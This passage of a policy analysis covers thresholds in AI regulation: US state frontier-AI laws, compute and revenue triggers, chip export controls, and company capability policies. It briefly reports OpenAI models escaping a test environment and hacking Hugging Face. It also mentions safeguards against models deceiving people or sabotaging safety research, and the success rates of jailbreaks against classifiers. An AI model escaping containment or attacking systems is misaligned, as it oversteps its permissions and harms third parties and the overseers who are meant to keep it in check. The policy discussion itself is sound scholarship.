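Lawmakers should start with the measure that best matches their purpose, then ask when a developer will know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may all decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that had this result.

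Training compute does well on timing and fairly well on measurement, but it predicts risk poorly. Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an "initial filter". They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure, since changing the threshold would not help if compute stopped being informative.

The group was more sceptical of general measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built very influential models, and leading American developers can be small by conventional measures such as headcount. A size test could also catch a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

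### What the three states enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The bill kept the 10^26 figure, replaced the cost test with a revenue test and dropped the liability for disasters. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July.

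The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with companies under common control, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

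Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company chooses the tests and safeguards itself.

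The three states' measures differ mostly in timing and enforcement. The differences appear in the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed version, which predates the governor's signature.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
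|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Further duties on large developers | None of those in the next two columns | File a disclosure statement every two years and share the regulator's costs | File a statement every year, share the costs and hire an independent auditor every year |
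| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Updating the definitions | A state department recommends changes every year from 2027 | The regulator can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 | The agency can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029 |

Illinois's biggest addition is its audit requirement. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not. Developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as, in effect, a national standard.

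The penalties are small. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, compared with a European maximum of at least 3 per cent. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions.

Updating the definitions will depend on the legislatures. New York's regulator can write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting duties, but the act does not expressly let it change the compute or revenue figure. California's reviewers must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets those criteria better than capability does, so the yearly review may be more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace compute with another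 measure.

SB 53 follows the expert group's advice by using compute only to identify developers, whose own tests then determine the safeguards. But it also uses the kind of general size measure that the group warned against. Requiring developers to meet both thresholds excludes a large manufacturer experimenting with AI, which will not reach 10^26 operations, but it also means the law covers fewer dangerous models. Suppose that 80 per cent of dangerous models exceed the compute threshold, and that companies with enough revenue built 75 per cent of those. The main duties would then cover only 60 per cent of dangerous models. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

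### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

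Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the worst dangers do not come from a single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method from a company that guarded it badly. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. Dozens of small models working together might do what one large model can do, although none of them would cross a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

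They also expect training compute to become harder to define. States would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a failed run from an earlier point, and whether the law covers a smaller model built to a more efficient design that a model above the threshold invented. States could decide differently even if they all set the same threshold, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below it.

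Dean Ball had already argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in 2024 that developers would try to stay below a compute threshold. Compute costs money, so companies want to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to. Ball contrasted this with company size, since companies generally want to grow.

Ball's argument supports a revenue test better than it supports the later proposal to count research spending, because research spending, like compute, is a cost. But a developer can train a model with less compute and still sell the same product, whereas a company that cuts its total research budget from $1.2 billion to $900 million risks falling behind its rivals. Research spending would therefore be harder to manipulate than compute, though easier than revenue.

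*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer article replying to critics such as Newsom, argues that start-ups would suffer most without a compute threshold. If regulators judged every model by its actual risk, every developer would have to pay for long, expensive tests, including thousands of tests on models very unlikely to be dangerous. A threshold that rises over time limits the testing to a few companies that can afford it. Regulators would then restrict only the models that failed.

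This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish thresholds altogether, but a much weaker one to Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a spending threshold would also spare start-ups. The article objects to such alternatives because the money spent on a model predicts its performance less well than compute does. To catch efficient models such as o1, it suggests counting compute used after training, or adding a clause for any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The clause would cover some of the efficient models that the threshold misses, but a developer could no longer tell from its training budget whether the law applied.

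### Do companies stay small to avoid regulation?

Companies that want to grow may still stop just short of a legal threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen measured the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

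Their method starts from the fact that large firms are rarer than small ones in a regular way. Without the rules, the number of firms N with n employees would roughly follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log N(n) = a − β log n

A firm that pays a wage of w has labour costs of wn if it has fewer than 50 employees. From 50 upwards it pays

(1 + τ)wn + F

where τ is the burden of the rules expressed as a tax on labour, and F is a fixed cost. A firm that would otherwise have employed 52 people may do better by stopping at 49. If enough firms do this, there will be too many just below 50 and too few just above. Firms much larger than 50 cross the threshold anyway, but the extra cost makes them smaller than they would have been.

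The French data show this pattern. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used the size of the departures from the line to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to society at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. The bunching below 50 employees is strong evidence of avoidance because it occurs exactly where the law changes. The loss estimates are less certain because they depend on the economists' model of how firms and wages adjust.

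AI developers are less likely to hold their sales at $500 million than French firms are to stay at 49 employees. Suppose, for illustration, that becoming a large frontier developer costs a company $10 million a year and that it keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. An extra $40 million in sales would cover that cost, so the company would gain by staying at $500 million only if its sales would otherwise be below $540 million. A company growing by 50 per cent a year would pass through that range in about ten weeks. The French rules raise the cost of every worker, and many firms with 49 employees have little prospect of rapid growth.

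A developer gives up income by staying below the revenue threshold but may save money by staying below the compute threshold. The main duties apply only to developers that exceed both, so a company can avoid them, however high its revenue, by training all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Who is caught

A company with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations has to meet all the duties, but only for its frontier models. If it also builds a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, its framework does not have to cover that model, even if the smaller model is better at programming. A law that applied to the company as a whole could cover both models.

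A small firm with a very capable model may have no duties at all. Suppose that a start-up with $30 million in sales trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

which is above the European threshold but only about a quarter of the American one. If the start-up used 2 × 10^26 operations instead, it would have to publish the basic facts and report incidents, but would not need a safety framework or face the civil penalties. That would remain true if it had raised $5 billion from investors, because investment is not revenue. It would also remain true for the rest of the year if its sales suddenly passed $500 million, because the test uses the previous year's figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover such a company as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion on research.

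The laws usually don't cover a company that modifies somebody else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that itself uses, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Neither law has a separate test for modified models like the one in SB 1047.

Foreign developers that publish their models' weights are not exempt. The revenue test is not limited to sales in America, and making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it. New York's act applies to models that operate even partly in the state, which could include one that a New Yorker downloads and runs. A Chinese technology group with large revenues would therefore have all the duties if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. An efficient model trained with a tenth of that would fall outside all three laws.

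Enforcing the duties abroad would be difficult. A state attorney general would have to sue a company that might have no office or property in the United States and prove how much compute it had used. A publisher of open weights also cannot see what people do with its model, so it may never discover an incident it would have to report. Even a successful lawsuit would not remove copies of the model already in circulation.

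### The first year of SB 53

Of the three laws, only SB 53 is in force so far, and its first official reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027. Most of the evidence about how it works comes from two episodes involving OpenAI.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. The group said the rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

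OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

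The dispute shows a weakness in letting developers write the rules that bind them. A company that writes a vague framework can more easily argue that it complied, so it is harder to sue than one that makes precise promises. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring companies to publish their frameworks, which lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did.

The second episode came in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the omission. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it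 results from a catastrophic risk, with its thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer can also qualify without injuring anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 uses a precursor to decide which developers have duties, but makes most incident reports depend on serious harm. Changing the compute threshold would not have fixed this, but a duty to report any unauthorised escape would have warned the state while the damage was still limited.

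In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026) likewise concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Which companies the law should cover is also an open question, and California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on it by 1 January 2027.

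## US export limits on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips show how companies respond when a government sets a technical threshold for computing hardware. The controls date from October 2022, and officials have revised them several times. Manufacturers publish their chips' specifications, so outsiders can compare each new product with the rule in force when it appeared.

### The harms and the buyers

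The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) identifies military modernisation as the main harm the controls target. It describes China using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens.

Earlier controls on Americans' support for weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to one. The Bureau argued that China had deliberately mixed civilian and military research, which made it hard to tell who would use a product. The chip limits avoid this problem by covering every buyer in China. An exporter needs a licence, and officials presume they will refuse it. Like the proxy offences Bystranowski describes, the limits drop the element that is hardest to prove.

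### Two tests in October 2022

A chip fell under the 2022 limits only if it met two tests. One used a processing score:

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The limit on computing performance was 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must keep sharing results.

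Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sold the A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is therefore 4,992, and its connection runs at exactly 600 GB/s, so it met both tests. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and did not have to reduce the processing score. According to Lenovo Press, the A800 differs from the A100 only in its connection speed, which is 400 GB/s.

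Nvidia started producing its slower chip for China in the third quarter of 2022, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't publish its rule until 7 October, but officials had told Nvidia in August that the A100 would need an export licence.

Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, which has a processing score of about 15,800. The main version of the H800, its counterpart for the Chinese market, kept that score but connected to other chips at 400 GB/s instead of 900. TechPowerUp (2023) reported a cut from 600 to 300 GB/s for the version sold as a plug-in card. Nvidia said, correctly, that these products fully complied with the rules.

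A slower connection between chips slows training more when communication takes up more of each step. Suppose each training step on A100s takes 0.9 seconds of calculation and 0.1 seconds of communication. The A800's connection is a third slower, so communication takes 0.15 seconds and the step takes only 5 per cent longer. If communication made up half of the A100 step, the step would take 25 per cent longer on A800s. Engineers can reduce the delay further by making chips calculate while they wait for data.

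### A new measure and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips it had not restricted could train AI models almost as well as restricted ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and named the processing score "total processing performance". Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, regardless of its connection speed, so Nvidia could no longer freely sell the A800 or H800 in China.

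Dropping the connection test left an obvious workaround, since a buyer could combine many smaller chips. The Bureau therefore added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip scoring at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density, which is its score divided by its area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. A manufacturer might replace one restricted chip scoring 4,800 with three chips scoring 1,600 each. If each new chip has an area of 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4 and it is still restricted. Spreading the same circuits over 800 square millimetres lowers the density to 2, so the chip is no longer restricted, but each chip then needs more than three times as much silicon.

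For some chips below these limits, the Bureau required exporters to give 25 days' notice of sales to China. The requirement covered chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the chip's speed as 296 trillion operations a second and its density as 2.9. At 8 bits per operation, its score is 2,368. It therefore needed neither a licence nor notice, but a chip 1.4 per cent faster would have required notice. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

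| Chip | Processing score | Connection (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 limits weakened Nvidia's export chip more than the 2022 limits had. A developer would need 6.7 H20s to match the processing power of one H100, which is a serious handicap in training. But the Bureau had limited processing, so Nvidia competed on memory speed, which often matters more for running a finished model. To produce each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads 4,000 GB/s and the H100 about 3,350, so reading 70 gigabytes of weights takes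 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 on the H100. SemiAnalysis found the H20 more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models.

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Officials had stopped using connection speed as a criterion 18 months earlier. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July it announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.

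The next revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), raised the limit. Officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, an example given in the rule, has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit. Each product's sales to China may not exceed half its sales in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The exporter must also show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders.

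### Smuggling and diversion

Companies can comply with the rule by redesigning their chips, but smugglers break it, either by taking chips into China directly or by diverting them through a buyer in another country. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as powerful as the H100, they supplied as much processing power as about 940,000 H20s. The Financial Times reported that analysts expected Nvidia to sell just over a million H20s in China that year. Smuggling could therefore have added about as much processing power as H20 sales, but the range of smuggling estimates is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

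Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at $2.8 million and rising. This is some further evidence that chips were still getting through and that buyers had to pay heavily for them, but it does not show how many were sold.

In 2023 the Bureau tried to block diversion by requiring licences for exports to many more countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it received the chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with quotas for individual countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

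That announcement left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. A year later, the Bureau issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licences everywhere and had needed them since 2023. The number of chips they bought in the meantime is unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice (Holland & Knight, 2026).

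### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese developer can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, without owning a chip or bringing one into China. This was generally lawful because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling access to computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

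The Bureau noted in October 2023 that Chinese companies were using foreign data centres and asked for comments on how to regulate cloud providers. Three years later, on 19 November 2026, a rule took effect that requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined processing score of 12 million, which equals 2,500 chips at the old limit of 4,800, or about 760 H100s.

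Such a cluster can perform 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would take 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for training. The new limit therefore allows a Chinese company to do a good deal of research abroad but makes training a frontier model there impractical without a licence. Data centres count together towards the limit if their operator links them to work as one. A customer might still spread its work across unlinked sites, which would be awkward for a single training run but easy for answering separate questions with a finished model.

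The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although many American companies operating there are exempt. It also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future exports.

No official figure exists for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the Bureau did not give one when it announced the rule. Downing reports that Nvidia had begun to require its cloud partners to reserve 51 per cent of capacity for customers from outside China. Nvidia would have had little reason to set this quota if Chinese customers had been taking only a small share.

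The change also raises a problem of fair warning, because an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion had good reason to think it was obeying the law. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that serving Chinese clients could expose data centres to lawsuits. Morrison Foerster says some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

### Whether the limits slowed Chinese developers

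DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, supplied the critics' best-known evidence in December 2024. It reported training its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's engineers had written software that overlapped communication with calculation, which reduced the handicap Nvidia had built into the H800. Nvidia could freely sell that chip in China until the 2023 rule, so V3 is mainly evidence that the 2022 threshold was set in the wrong place. It is weaker evidence of what a tighter limit can do, though critics conclude that scarcity made Chinese companies efficient.

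Supporters of the limits can also cite DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Chinese companies would benefit from having the limits lifted, but they also benefit from telling investors that they can manage without American chips, which makes his admission more credible.

The gap between the two countries' models is harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Without the limits, Chinese companies might have caught up, or they might have stayed behind anyway for lack of money, data or experience. Researchers have no comparison group for China, whereas they could compare American states that restricted cold medicine at different times.

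Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that they had spurred Chinese competitors while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 to 50 per cent. Huang had a financial interest in the matter, since Nvidia had lost billions of dollars in sales. Still, if Chinese manufacturers use the extra customers to improve their chips, limits that work now could become less effective later.

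All this evidence concerns commercial AI, but the limits were originally aimed at military harm. Public evidence does not show whether they delayed a weapon or made one less accurate. Military projects also might not suffer first, because the Chinese government can give military buyers priority when chips are scarce. The limits could then slow the whole industry while barely affecting the armed forces, at least until the military needed more computing power than the country could spare.

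### Civilian users

Since the limits cover every buyer in China, a hospital training a model to read scans faces the same presumption of refusal as a missile designer. How over-inclusive the limits are depends on the harm they are meant to prevent. If the aim is to prevent particular military uses, most of the users denied chips are probably harmless. Morrison Foerster describes a broader aim of limiting Chinese companies' ability to build frontier models for both military and civilian purposes. A government with that aim would count a setback for a Chinese chatbot as a success. Officials can therefore make the limits seem much better matched to the harm by defining the harm more broadly.

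The 2023 rule was meant to spare ordinary consumers, so it exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A few powerful gaming chips scored more, and their exporters had to notify the Bureau. The rule still affected gamers, because the same hardware can also run AI. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores, which brought its score just under 4,800.

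Uncertainty about the rule also burdens transactions that it does not cover. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that smaller businesses unable to understand the 2022 rule might refuse lawful sales to be safe. The Bureau denied that the rule was so complex but simplified the calculation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the AI Diffusion Rule would cover mainstream products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size". The association represents chip companies and wanted fewer restrictions, but it identified a real weakness. A single chip is harmless, and a limit on individual chips cannot distinguish a researcher with four from a developer with 40,000. The November 2026 threshold is better in this respect because it counts the computing power a data centre supplies.

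### Lessons for limits on training

The chip limits suggest that a company will design products to fall just below a numerical threshold if doing so keeps a valuable enough market open. They also show that when a rule limits only one of several quantities that make a product useful, a company can reduce that quantity and preserve the others. Nvidia reduced connection speed in 2022 and processing power in 2023, each time keeping as much as it could of what customers wanted. A developer facing a limit on training compute can similarly spend more on data or on computation after training.

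Nvidia, however, could lose a whole national market by selling a chip above the export limit, while a developer that crosses the European threshold may still sell its model but takes on extra duties. Developers should therefore try less hard than Nvidia to stay under their threshold, though they should try harder under an outright ban on large training runs.

Limits on chips are also easier to enforce than thresholds on training compute. A chip's area and speed are fixed when it leaves the factory, and a laboratory can test a sample. Proposals for an international cap on training rely on tracking chips partly because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. A training run leaves nothing that officials can test to measure the FLOP used, so they depend largely on the developer's records. When Nvidia redesigned the H100, it had to advertise the new specifications to sell the chip,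 and SemiAnalysis could publish them within weeks. A developer that trimmed a training run to stay below a threshold would not need to tell anyone.

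## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company policies and US bills

A capability trigger makes duties depend on what tests show an AI model can do, such as whether it could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Testing is necessary because this can't be looked up the way an exporter can read a chip's speed from its specification sheet. Developers wrote the first capability triggers into their own safety policies. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would let the federal government act on similar findings.

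### From a threat to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the laboratory sets its triggers. Staff start with a threat scenario, such as a poorly funded group planning a biological attack. They then identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in that scenario, and call this a critical capability level. Before the first release of a new frontier model, they test how close it comes to that level. They try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that a real attacker might use, because these may help it succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail.

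The company also sets a lower alert threshold, which should warn staff if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In simplified form,

alert threshold = critical level − (monthly improvement × months between tests) − testing error

Suppose the critical level is a score of 70, models gain 3 points a month, staff test every four months, and a test can understate a model's ability by 8 points. Models gain 12 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be 70 − 12 − 8 = 50. If progress doubled to 6 points a month, the company would have to lower the threshold to 38 or test twice as often. In practice, Google DeepMind relies on expert judgement as well as scores.

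A model that reaches the alert threshold needs a response plan. This usually includes security measures, to prevent theft of the weights, and deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse. If the model has reached the critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release. If staff decide that the model is still far from the critical level, they may instead move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets the company avoid acting on an inconvenient result.

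An alternative is to limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they specify an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that AI developers have not done this because they lack the accident records and well-understood failures that make such estimates reliable. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to harm than compute is. Their main weakness is that they don't account for how people will use the model after release.

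### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* use the same basic method, but their thresholds differ. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
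| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Hacking | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
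| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | Could replace any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost, or has substantially accelerated progress |

The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. An AI system that did all of a laboratory's research at three times the cost of its staff would meet Anthropic's definition. The system would be too expensive to meet Google DeepMind's test for automation, though it might still meet the test for acceleration.

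Anthropic's other test for automated research, which is unusually precise, is whether the rate of progress has doubled. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, that year's advance is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an advance of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic also asks whether AI could plausibly have caused much of the doubling, since a company might have achieved it by hiring more people.

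The thresholds for weapons are vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean helping 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Google DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" is similarly vague. A law that copied such wording would give much less warning than a compute threshold, because two honest evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether the law applied.

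### What companies promise if rivals continue

A threshold matters only if crossing it changes what the company does. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

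Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it does not specify the tests they should use. It promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay its most capable models until it can make such an argument. It accepts that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge.

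Google DeepMind also considers competitors' models. If another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind's staff may conclude that releasing their own would add little risk. That can be true of each release on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the safeguards for all of them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that tests AI models, found that eight of 12 developers' policies included conditions for halting development. The companies themselves decide whether those conditions apply and can rewrite them. The state laws on frontier AI require large developers to follow their published frameworks but let them choose the thresholds.

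### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Under Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, and otherwise had to apply a stricter set called ASL-3. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but could no longer rule it out.

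Part of the evidence came from a trial described in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. Small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Plans from the internet-only group scored an average of 25 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for the group using Opus 4, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. The groups were too small for a precise estimate, and a good plan is far from a working weapon, but the result made it hard to argue that the model was safely below the threshold.

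The stricter safeguards included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous conversations. Anthropic had tested prototype classifiers on an earlier model. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. Adding the classifiers increased compute use by about 24 per cent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests.

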